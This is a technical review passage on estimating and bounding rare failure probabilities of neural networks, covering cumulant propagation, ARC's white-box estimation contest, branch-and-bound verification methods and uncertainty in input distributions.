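Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about mean squared error, averaged over random weights. For a network of width $n$, Monte Carlo sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each to reach an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. The basic algorithm matches sampling, needing at most on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations. The factorised algorithm needs at most on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of $n$.

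Both theorems assume that the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$ and that the inputs are standard normal. The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows without limit. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although the authors expect that more work would remove this restriction. The target error may not shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$, and the faster result also requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most of order $1/n^2$. Neither theorem gives a minimum width for the advantage to appear.

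The theorems also concern averages over networks and inputs, so they cannot guarantee anything about a particular network. They do not cover tail probabilities, because the threshold function is not a polynomial.

This method is weakest on deep networks. For a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of the order-$K$ estimate, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. At width 256, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply the bound on the third-order error by $8^3=512$. The error of sampling, measured the same way, does not grow with depth.

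### Tests at width 256

The experiments tested $K$ from 1 to 4 on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. The reference values came from about 17 billion samples per network. The error fell with width at the predicted rate once the networks were wide enough, but in narrow networks a higher $K$ could make the estimate worse.

| Hidden layers, width 256 | Factorised cumulant propagation compared with sampling at equal computation |
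|---|---|
| 2 | Mean squared error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once $K$ reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, which replaces random inputs with evenly spread ones, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. The smooth activation functions GELU and tanh gave similar results to ReLU.

These comparisons measure arithmetic operations rather than running time. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling does, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code for hardware. Most of the running time goes to operations that make up a small share of the arithmetic, so better code might close the gap.

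### The rare-event test

In the experiment most relevant to tail risk, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They ran the factorised algorithm with $K=3$ on networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers before the threshold. They drew 205 sets of random weights, grouped the results by the size of the true probability, and compared them with 5,695 Monte Carlo samples, which take about as much computation as the algorithm.

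With that many samples, a single failure corresponds to a probability of about 0.00018. Below that level, sampling has a larger typical error than answering zero every time. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million. Sampling would need roughly 6 million samples to be as accurate there, more than 1,000 times as many as it had. Cumulant propagation remained more accurate than sampling and three other baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 0.00018.

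The result is much better than in the two-input example because each number before the threshold is a weighted sum of 256 terms with random weights, which makes its distribution close to Gaussian. The third cumulant accounts for much of the remaining difference. The error was a typical value over many random networks, so an individual network could have a larger error.

### Training on the estimate

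Like the Gaussian estimates, cumulant estimates can guide training. Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher had random weights and width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. Ordinary training measures the mismatch between their outputs on sampled inputs, while mechanistic distillation estimates the average mismatch from the two networks' weights and adjusts the student to reduce it. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used similar compute per step.

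One likely reason is that the student's weights stop being random as soon as training starts. The Alignment Research Center explains that the algorithm begins with a Gaussian and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, whereas in a trained network a particular higher-order departure can matter far more. Suppose the output in the two-input example also jumps by 100 for one input in a million. The jump barely changes the variance, but it adds about 1 to the third cumulant and 100 to the fourth. The fourth-order formula then puts the effect of the jump in the wrong part of the distribution, giving a probability of about 11% for an output above 4 when the true probability is still 0.24%.

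ARC's researchers conjecture more broadly that estimates from the weights can always match sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) disproves only a stronger version, that such estimates can always beat sampling.

### A public contest on deeper networks

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows". The organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but entrants could use any method, including sampling.

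Each program entered in the contest receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every unit in the final layer. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* defines the score as the mean squared error of those estimates multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used. The fraction has a floor so that inaccurate programs can't win just because they use little compute. Since the score doesn't measure accuracy in the tail, a program could do well and still be useless for estimating rare failures.

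The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers, and the best entries appeared to combine variants of third-order cumulant propagation with learned corrections. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that Phase 1 kept the width at 256 and raised the depth to 32. Its budget of 272 billion operations was enough for about 65,000 runs of a network.

At this depth, the published moment and cumulant methods performed worse than improved sampling and a technique called spherical cubature. Most of the evidence comes from participants' forum reports. *A technique census of Phase 1*, by a participant who posts as jamesrahenry, collected the findings on 13 August 2026. In one participant's tests, ARC's third-order algorithm gave a 46-fold gain at depth 4 but only a 1.3-fold gain at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out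 of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

According to the same survey, a small error in one layer's estimated mean passes to the next at almost full size, so errors accumulate over 32 layers. One participant found that multiplying by a constant of about 0.992 reduced the Gaussian method's mean squared error roughly threefold. This matched third-order propagation with 1/500 of the computation, but nobody had derived the constant from theory. Several participants had also concluded that third cumulants made the final estimate worse, but the survey traces some of those results to a sign error in a standard formula. With the correct sign and the true cumulants, the estimate at the last layer improved about tenfold.

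The outputs of a ReLU network without biases scale with its input, so doubling the input doubles every output. Spherical cubature uses this property to calculate the average output as the average input length, which has an exact formula, times the average output over inputs of length one. Participants computed the second average with 66,048 fixed directions, arranged so that every polynomial up to degree five has exactly the right average. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a mean squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the contest's Monte Carlo reference.

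This method still runs the network on every direction, so it is more like sampling than cumulant propagation. It also has much the same difficulty with rare events as sampling does. If only one direction in a million leads to failure, a fixed set of 66,048 will most likely contain none.

jamesrahenry (2026), in the consolidated *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, adds a measurement that helps explain why sampling won. On networks of the Phase 1 size, an analytic estimate without learned corrections and plain sampling had about the same error when both used as much computation as 512 runs. The contest paid for more than 100 times as many runs. Extra samples keep reducing the error of sampling, while the analytic estimate has a fixed error that more computation does not reduce. Width helped the analytic method: the depth at which sampling overtook it rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at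 least 48 at width 1,024.

The accumulated error seems to matter more than the Gaussian form. A participant called trim_qewas gave a Gaussian method the true means and covariances at every layer, which a real entry would not have. The method scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than the roughly 9 × 10⁻⁸ of the best published entry. Supplying each unit's true third and fourth cumulants as well lowered the score to 0.8 × 10⁻⁸. So higher cumulants contain useful information even at depth 32, but the available algorithms cannot calculate them accurately enough.

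Team Puffi, which submitted that best published entry, developed a cumulant method that replaced the full fourth-order table with a compressed version fitted on other random networks. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's factorised third-order algorithm, but still about eight times that of cubature. The team's stronger entry used cubature for the main estimate and a cumulant-based calculation at layer 9 to correct part of its error. In the team's tests, the correction lowered the final error by 18%, which suggests that cumulants may be more useful at this depth for supplementing sampling than for replacing it.

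The published methods may not be the best ones. The leaders had published nothing when the survey of 13 August appeared. Five days later, jamesrahenry reported that the organisers had removed two entries with extraordinarily low errors from the public ranking. The new leader had an error about a fifth that of the best cubature entries and had not described its method either.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. This gives a depth-to-width ratio of 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's algorithm beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, but the organisers do not appear to have published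 final results for either phase by early December, so it remains unclear whether the wider networks changed the outcome.

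## How can the probability of failure be bounded with a guarantee?

We can bound a failure probability with certainty by cutting the input space into boxes, proving which boxes are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adding up their probabilities. The true failure probability is at least the total for the unsafe boxes, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes. For networks with about five inputs, current programs take between a minute and an hour to reduce the undecided probability to between 0.2 and 8 percentage points. These bounds are useful when the failure probability is a few percent, but they are usually too wide for rarer failures.

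### Limits on the output for one box

A box gives each input a range. Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound the output. It carries these ranges through the network one operation at a time. If $x_1$ lies between 2 and 4 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2, the ReLUs in the two-input example leave these ranges unchanged, and the output lies between 2 and 6.

Such limits always hold, but they can be far too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how the numbers depend on each other. For example, if a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ for $x$ between 2 and 4, the output is always 1. The two units range from 2 to 4 and from 1 to 3, so interval arithmetic only shows that the output lies between −1 and 3.

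CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids much of this error by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs. On one box it works as follows:

1. For each unit, find limits $l$ and $u$ on the number $z$ that enters its ReLU.
2. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, the unit stays on or off throughout the box, so it is already linear.
3. Otherwise, enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1 for the lower one:
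$$a z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$
4. Work backwards from the output and replace each unit with one of its lines. For an upper limit, use the upper line where the unit's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative.
5. This leaves one linear function of the inputs that is never below the output. Its maximum over the box is at a corner, which the signs of its coefficients identify.

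Swapping the lines in step 4 gives the lower limit. In the example with $x$ between 2 and 4, both units are always on, so CROWN gets $x-(x-1)=1$ exactly. CROWN is less accurate when units can switch between on and off. For a unit with limits −1 and 3, the upper line is $0.75(z+1)$, which equals 0.75 at $z=0$, where the ReLU equals 0. Errors like this build up over many layers, but Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN's limits become exact as the box shrinks to a point.

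### Adding up the boxes

Branch and bound turns limits on the network's output into limits on the probability of failure. It labels a box of inputs unsafe if every input in it leads to a failure, safe if none does, and undecided otherwise, then splits the undecided boxes.

In the two-input example, we can cut each input's range at 0, 2 and 4. This gives 16 boxes, some of them infinitely large. An input is negative with probability 0.5, between 0 and 2 with probability 0.4772, between 2 and 4 with probability 0.0227, and above 4 with probability 0.0000317. Since the inputs are independent, we get the probability of each box by multiplying the probabilities of its two ranges.

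| Boxes | Output | Label | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one input above 4 | Above 4 | Unsafe | 0.000063 |
| Both inputs between 2 and 4 | 4 to 8 | Unsafe | 0.000516 |
| One input between 2 and 4, the other between 0 and 2 | 2 to 6 | Undecided | 0.021685 |
| All others | At most 4 | Safe | 0.977736 |

The box in the second row contains one harmless point, the corner (2, 2), but a single point has probability zero. The unsafe boxes have a total probability of 0.00058, and adding the undecided boxes raises it to 0.0223. The failure probability lies between these two totals.

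Now take the undecided box with $x_1$ between 2 and 4 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2, and halve both sides. One of the four new boxes is safe, because its inputs are at most 3 and 1. Another is unsafe, because its inputs are at least 3 and 1, and it has probability 0.00018. The remaining two have outputs between 3 and 5, so they stay undecided, with a total probability of 0.00336. The mirror-image box, with the inputs exchanged, splits in the same way. The new limits are

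$$0.00058+2\times0.00018=0.0009\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.0009+2\times0.00336=0.0077.$$

The true value, 0.00237, lies between the lower and upper limits. The upper limit is now below 1%, which proves that the 99% VaR is at most 4.

Halving the undecided boxes once more puts the failure probability between 0.0014 and 0.0042. From then on, each round roughly halves the gap between these limits and doubles the number of undecided boxes. The gap falls below a tenth of the true probability when the boxes have sides of 1/32, with 128 of them still undecided. Plain sampling needed about 42,000 network evaluations for a relative error of 10%, and that error isn't guaranteed.

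### Choosing which inputs to split

The program of Boetius and colleagues always cuts the undecided boxes with the highest probability, along one input at a time. It uses interval arithmetic to estimate which cut would improve the limits most. When a box extends to infinity, the program cuts it at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, so the outermost box soon has a negligible probability. The program needs a formula for the probability of a box. Correlated Gaussian inputs lack one, but the program can start from independent inputs and add a linear layer to correlate them.

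The limits are valid at every step, so a user can stop at any time. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the limits converge to the true probability, unless the output has a nonzero probability of exactly equaling the threshold. Their proof does not cover the rule for choosing cuts that worked best in practice, but it does cover a variant that regularly cuts the longest side instead and performed about as well.

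They tested the program on the ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score, again with uniformly distributed inputs. In these networks, the advice with the lowest score is the one recommended, so a violation means the network ranks "clear of conflict" last. The networks are named by their numbers in the benchmark.

| Network | Limits after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact failure rate |
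|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact rates come from a different program that took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours on faster hardware. After an hour, the limits prove that network 4,9 fails less often than the other two, but the upper and lower limits still differ by a factor of more than three. Guaranteed limits take much more computation than a statistical estimate. About 26,000 random samples would give an equally narrow interval for network 5,8 with 99.9% confidence, and a network this small can process them in seconds.

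### Splitting on units instead of inputs

Boxes fit a slanted boundary badly. In the two-input example, most of the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is the diagonal line $x_1+x_2=4$, so some boxes will always lie across it. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) avoids this problem by splitting on the hidden units. It treats negative and non-negative values of a unit's incoming number as separate cases, so the ReLU is linear in each. Splitting on both units of the two-input example gives the four quadrants of the exact calculation, so the lower and upper limits meet at 0.00237.

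A larger network has too many units for this, so BaB-prob splits on only some of them and uses linear bounds like CROWN's for the rest. It computes the probability that these bounds lie on the safe side of the threshold, and stops once it can answer a yes-or-no question. In the experiments, the question was whether the output was safe with probability at least 95%, and each program had two minutes to answer. The table gives the share of problems that each approach solved. For BaB-prob, it shows the better of two versions.

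| Benchmark | Inputs | Splitting on inputs | Splitting on units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP text classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on inputs, tested here with Boetius and colleagues' program, did better with five inputs and much worse with hundreds. However, the noise in the image tests was small, and a network that fails 4% of the time would pass the 95% requirement. In a preliminary test on tiny networks, Wang and Tsiotras also cut off the outermost 0.3% of the noise because the programs require bounded inputs. That 0.3% is larger than the entire failure probability in the two-input example.

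Splitting on units also makes the probabilities harder to compute, because the resulting regions have slanted sides and their probabilities generally have no simple formula. Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. Their theorem guarantees a correct answer if the probabilities are exact, but the experiments provide only statistical confidence, which was above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems solved.

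An approach from 2023, the probabilistic star or ProbStar, also splits on units, but it follows whole sets of inputs forward through the network. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a ProbStar by a centre $c$, a matrix $V$, a normally distributed vector $\alpha$ and a list of linear conditions $C\alpha\le d$. The set contains the points $c+V\alpha$ that meet the conditions, and its probability is

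$$P(C\alpha\le d),\qquad \alpha\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

A weighted sum changes only $c$ and $V$. A ReLU that could be on or off splits the star in two, and each half gets one more condition. In the two-input example, the first unit splits the star into a half with $\alpha_1\ge0$, whose coordinates don't change, and a half with $\alpha_1<0$, whose first coordinate becomes zero. At the output, the method adds the failure condition to every star and sums the resulting probabilities.

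If every star is included, this is the exact sum over linear regions. To save time, ProbStar can drop stars below a chosen probability, and their total probability becomes the gap between the lower and upper limits. Calculating a star's probability usually requires numerical integration, so a strict guarantee would also have to allow for the integration error. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that combines ordinary yes-or-no verification with probability calculations of this kind.

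### Using samples to choose the cuts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, go back to boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, but use samples to decide where to cut. Their program repeats these steps:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random inputs from the box. If some are safe and others unsafe, discard most of those whose outputs are far from the threshold.
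3. Fit a regression tree to the remaining samples. The tree cuts one input at a time so that the outputs on each side of a cut are as similar as possible, with a correction that discourages long, thin boxes.
4. Use CROWN to label each of the tree's boxes as safe, unsafe or undecided.

The samples affect only where the cuts fall. CROWN still has to prove every label, so an unlucky sample can slow the program down but cannot make the limits wrong.

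Li and colleagues tested the program on nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. They counted an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" had the lowest score, so their failure probabilities are not comparable with those of Boetius and colleagues. They also tested it on networks with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units that control a simulated landing of a Falcon 9 rocket. The rocket must not steer further in the direction it already tilts. The table shows the gap between the lower and upper limits in percentage points.

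| Test | Gap with regression trees | Time | Gap with ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks | 1.5 to 7.6 | 47 to 386 s | 4.6 to 12.0 | 145 to 747 s |
| Rocket network 1, left tilt | 7.9 | 13 s | 35.7 | 117 s |
| Rocket network 1, right tilt | 23.1 | 19 s | 55.4 | 225 s |
| Rocket network 0, left tilt | 26.5 | 24 s | 83.2 | 225 s |
| Rocket network 0, right tilt | 65.2 | 34 s | 71.5 | 141 s |

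The comparison of times favours regression trees because that program ran on a graphics processor, while ProbStar ran on ordinary processor cores. Without parallel computing, regression trees were still faster on every network. The bounds for the rocket are wider partly because the programs stopped earlier, ignoring undecided regions with a probability below 0.1%, compared with 0.001% for ACAS Xu. Even so, a gap of 65 percentage points means at least 650 boxes remained undecided.

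A method with a wider gap between its limits can still give a more useful lower limit. For ACAS Xu network 1,6, regression trees put the failure probability between 0% and 1.5%, which does not show whether the network ever fails. ProbStar had a wider gap of 6.3 points, but it found failures with a total probability of at least 0.28%. On all nine networks, ProbStar's lower limit was at least as high as that of regression trees. If both intervals are correct, the true probability lies where they overlap, which for network 1,6 is between 0.28% and 1.5%.

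Li and colleagues also compared their program with a basic branch-and-bound method that always cuts the longest side in half. The basic method ran for more than two hours on each of the nine networks without meeting the stopping rule, but they do not report the bounds it had reached. A fairer comparison used nine networks with the smooth activation function tanh and gave both programs at most half an hour. The basic method left gaps of 1.6 to 23.2 points between its bounds, compared with 1.4 to 7.8 for their regression-tree program.

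Most of the improvement came from the tree's choice of cuts, which reduced the average gap from about 6.5 to 3.4 points on ACAS Xu and from about 92 to 25 points on the rocket, compared with cutting the longest side. The best time to switch from longest-side cuts to the tree's cuts differed between the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues chose the ACAS Xu settings by trying 250 combinations on network 1,6, which then had the narrowest gap of the nine networks. The ACAS Xu result may therefore somewhat overstate how well the method works.

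### Why the gap is hard to close

Only boxes that cross the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs stay undecided once the boxes are small. With two inputs, the boundary is a line, so halving the sides of the boxes doubles the number that cross it. With $n$ inputs, the boundary has $n-1$ dimensions, so halving the sides multiplies that number by $2^{n-1}$ but only halves the gap. That means about 16 times as many boxes with five inputs and 256 times as many with nine. Better cuts reduce the number of boxes at the start, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has this problem in the worst case.

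The number of inputs can affect the running time much more than the size of the network. Boetius and colleagues tested their program on networks that use US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The program had to decide whether the predictions met a fairness requirement for men and women. It took less than 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but more than an hour with eight. For a version with four inputs, enlarging the hidden layer to as many as 10,000 units hardly changed the time. They suggest that the larger networks did not have a more complicated decision boundary, since the task did not need one.

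Low failure probabilities are hard to prove because the upper limit includes the probability of every undecided box. To prove that a network fails on less than one in a million inputs, a program has to prove safe a set of boxes that holds at least 99.9999% of the probability. In the ACAS Xu tests, a single ignored box could hold up to ten times the permitted failure probability, and the widest gap between the lower and upper limits consisted of at least 7,600 such boxes.

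But a rare failure can be easy to bound if most inputs are far from the boundary. Suppose we lower the mean of both inputs in the two-input example to −3. The network is safe whenever neither input exceeds 2, which is now five standard deviations above the mean. A single box is therefore enough to prove that the failure probability is below 6 in 10 million. The true value is about 3 in a trillion, so the bound is very loose, but it may be enough for a safety requirement. Problems in which only a few inputs vary are also easier. When Boetius and colleagues varied two of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network by up to 5% of their range, the program took an average of 21 seconds to bound the probability of each possible piece of advice.

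### Bounding the whole distribution function

Branch and bound usually deals with one threshold, whereas Kofnov and colleagues bound the entire CDF by extending their exact calculation for ReLU networks to other activation functions and input densities. They replace the network with two ReLU networks, one whose output is never lower than the original's and one whose output is never higher. For a smooth activation function such as tanh, they build these networks by bounding the function above and below with short straight segments. Lines between points on the curve lie above it where it bends upwards and below it where it bends downwards, and tangents do the opposite. Kofnov and colleagues also bound the input density above and below with functions that are constant on small pieces of the input space.

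Writing $f^-\le f\le f^+$ for the networks and $p^-\le p\le p^+$ for the densities, we get

$$\int_{\{f^+(x)\le y\}}p^-(x)\,dx\;\le\;F_Y(y)\;\le\;\int_{\{f^-(x)\le y\}}p^+(x)\,dx.$$

The left side is a lower limit because it integrates an underestimate of the density over only the inputs where $f^+$ is at most $y$, and $f$ is also at most $y$ at all of those inputs. Both integrals have exact formulas. More segments and smaller pieces bring the limits closer together, and Kofnov and colleagues prove that both limits converge to the true CDF wherever it has no jump.

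These limits also bound the VaR at every level. The 99% VaR is at least the output where the upper curve reaches 99% and at most the output where the lower curve does. Bounding the CVaR also requires a limit on the largest output, which interval arithmetic can supply because the method assumes bounded inputs. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so the limits apply only within a chosen box, and any probability outside it has to be added to the uncertainty.

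The tests again had at most three random inputs. One network, with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, predicts the progress of diabetes. With noise on one measurement, the average distance between its curves was 1.3 percentage points. Across the tests on iris flowers and wines, the averages ranged from 0.008 to 7.6 percentage points, though the smallest came from only two cases. The curves are closest where the CDF is nearly flat, as it is in the tail, so the limits on the probability of a rare failure may be tighter than these averages.

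### What the guarantee covers

A guaranteed interval applies to one network, one input distribution and one definition of failure. If the network is trained further, the interval has to be recalculated from scratch. If real inputs follow a different distribution, the network's failure rate can lie outside the interval. Bounds that hold for many distributions at once require additional methods.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), computing $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1 in double precision, a standard number format that cannot store $2^{53}+1$ exactly. Subtracting before adding gives 1, so the result depends on the order of the operations. *TAO* (2025) notes that this order can vary between the systems that run a network, and that a network certified by a proof about exact numbers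 can fail in practice.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen to real verifiers. They searched for inputs that broke the robustness guarantees of a trained network, and they also built networks that made a verifier give wrong results. Boetius and colleagues say they do not account for rounding errors, although their method could be extended to do so. Li and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

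Rounding usually matters less for a probability than for a yes-or-no proof, which a single input can refute. In the two-input example, an error of one millionth in the output would change the failure probability by only about 5 in a billion, far less than the gaps in any of these experiments. But someone could build a network to exploit rounding, using very large weights to make the computed output wrong for most inputs. A strict guarantee therefore requires rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and allowing for rounding in the network as it actually runs.

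## What happens when the input distribution is wrong?

A wrong input distribution can change the estimated failure probability by a factor of 100, even if every later step of the calculation is exact. In the two-input example, changing only the correlation between the inputs can produce an error this large. The usual remedy is to replace the single distribution with a set of distributions that fit what is known, and to find the lowest and highest failure probabilities in that set. The range between them is often wide, because there is usually little evidence about the tail or about dependence between inputs.

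### Where input distributions come from

A sensor's data sheet typically gives an accuracy or a standard deviation, and an engineer then assumes a normal distribution. Repeated measurements show more of the distribution's shape, but 100 readings contain on average only one from the worst 1%. Historical data can cover many more cases, but only from past conditions. A simulator can produce any number of inputs, though only of the kinds its programmers thought to include. Experts can often give a few percentiles, and Troffaes and Destercke (2011), in *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling*, point out that these lead naturally to bounds on a CDF instead of a single curve.

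An input distribution is least reliable in its tail. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) note in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* that tail models extrapolate beyond the data, where they are hard to check. Dependence between inputs is harder to establish than the distribution of each input, according to Iskandar (2026) in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*. Inputs may be dependent because they share a physical cause, such as fog that degrades a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

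### Correlation and heavy tails

The table changes the inputs of the two-input example but keeps the mean of each at 0 and its variance at 1.

| Inputs | Probability of an output above 4 |
|---|---|
| Normal, correlation −0.5 | 0.0094% |
| Normal, independent | 0.24% |
| Normal, correlation +0.5 | 1.05% |
| Normal, $x_2$ equal to $x_1$ or $-x_1$ with equal probability | 1.14% |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | 0.84% |

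The first three rows differ because $x_1+x_2$ has variance $2+2\rho$ at correlation $\rho$. The threshold of 4 is therefore 4 standard deviations from the mean at a correlation of −0.5, but only 2.31 at +0.5. The failure probability rises about 110-fold, although the distribution of each input stays the same. A small sample leaves the failure probability uncertain. With 30 pairs of measurements and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.36 to 0.36, which corresponds to failure probabilities between 0.026% and 0.76%.

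The correlation coefficient can also be zero when the inputs are dependent. In the fourth row the two inputs are uncorrelated, but they always have the same absolute value, so they become extreme together. Half the time they also have the same sign, and the network then fails whenever both exceed 2.

The heavy-tailed row uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. Its density is $2/[\pi(1+x^2)^2]$. The failure probability is 3.6 times higher than with normal inputs, and the ratio grows at higher output thresholds. An output above 8 has a probability of about 1 in 1,050, compared with 8 in a billion for normal inputs. A single input above 4 is present in 73% of failures, compared with 3% for normal inputs, so the importance sampling scheme centred on (2, 2) would concentrate its samples in the wrong region. Yet 100 readings of one heavy-tailed input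 have a 54% chance of containing none above 4 or below −4.

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, ran a similar comparison on a trained network with one hidden layer of 32 units, which classifies small images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Kishida generated inputs from six distributions that all had the mean and covariance of the real images of the digit 6. The network recognised every input from the uniform and normal distributions, so a test with normal noise alone would have found no errors. It recognised 98.6% of inputs from the lognormal, 97.3% from the power law and 94.3% from Student's t. Over the worst fifth of inputs, the score for 6 was on average 4.28 above the best other score for the normal distribution, but 0.09 below it for Student's t.

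### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, consists of a lower and an upper CDF. It stands for every distribution whose CDF lies between them:

$$\underline F(x)\le F(x)\le\overline F(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Iskandar describes how to build a probability box from sparse information such as a minimum, a maximum and a mean. Each extra fact narrows the box, and a fully known distribution reduces it to a single curve.

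Suppose we know only that each input's CDF in the example lies between those of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 0.9 and 1.1. The inputs themselves need not be normally distributed. Raising an input never lowers the output, so the failure probability is lowest and highest when the input CDFs lie on these bounds. If the inputs are independent, the lowest is 0.084% and the highest is 0.52%.

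Dropping the assumption of independence widens the range much more. Fan, Park and Xu (2023), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport*, start from the Makarov bounds, which limit the distribution of a sum when only the distribution of each term is known. The upper limit here is

$$P(\text{failure})\le\min_a\big\{P(x_1>a)+P(x_2>4-a)\big\},\qquad 0\le a\le4.$$

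The bound holds because the output cannot exceed 4 unless at least one input passes its share of the threshold. The bound is smallest at $a=2$, where it equals $2\times2.275\%=4.55\%$. A joint distribution can reach this limit by pairing the top 4.55% of both inputs in reverse order, so that an input slightly above 2 is paired with one slightly below 2, and every such pair adds up to more than 4. Perfect correlation is not the worst case, since it gives only 2.3%. Fan and colleagues extend the Makarov bounds to terms whose own distributions are also uncertain.

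| What is known about the inputs | Possible failure probabilities |
|---|---|
| Standard normal and independent | 0.24% |
| Each in the p-box, independent | 0.084% to 0.52% |
| Standard normal, dependence unknown | 0.0032% to 4.6% |
| Each in the p-box, dependence unknown | 0.0004% to 6.9% |
| Mean 0, variance 1, uncorrelated, nothing else | 0 to 15% |

Earlier work often assumed that inputs were independent. *Probability bound analysis* (2020), which applies p-boxes to medical decision models, lists this assumption among its limitations. Iskandar's later method removes the assumption. In an illustrative risk model, the analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges of outcomes.

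### Carrying a p-box through a network

A computer can represent a p-box approximately as a Dempster–Shafer structure, which is a finite list of intervals, each with a probability. The intervals may overlap. In the p-box above, for example, the 1% of probability between the 97th and 98th percentiles lies somewhere between 1.69 and 2.26. The lower limit on an event's probability is the total probability of the intervals entirely inside the event, and the upper limit is the total for all intervals at least partly inside it.

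Adding two such structures means adding every interval of one to every interval of the other. If the inputs are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the two intervals' probabilities. If the dependence is unknown, Iskandar treats the probability of each combination as a variable and uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest total that agree with both inputs.

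Adding intervals discards information about how the units depend on each other, as in ordinary interval arithmetic. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, reduces this loss with zonotopes, slanted boxes that can represent linear relations between units. The method turns each combination of input intervals into a zonotope, gives it the product of the intervals' probabilities, and carries it through the whole network. The inputs must be independent because the method multiplies their probabilities.

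For known forms of dependence, they use a copula $C(u,v)$, which is the probability that the first input lies in the lowest fraction $u$ of its distribution and the second in the lowest fraction $v$ of its own. It equals $uv$ for independent inputs and $\min(u,v)$ for inputs that always rise together.

The methods were compared on a toy network with two inputs and two ReLU units, with each input divided into 1,000 intervals. The table shows the bounds on the probability that one output is at least 2. For uniform inputs, the exact probability is 25%.

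| Method | Uniform inputs | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, without a copula | 6.2% to 50.2% | 0.3% to 18.2% |
| Intervals, with a copula | 24.8% to 25.2% | 6.4% to 9.3% |
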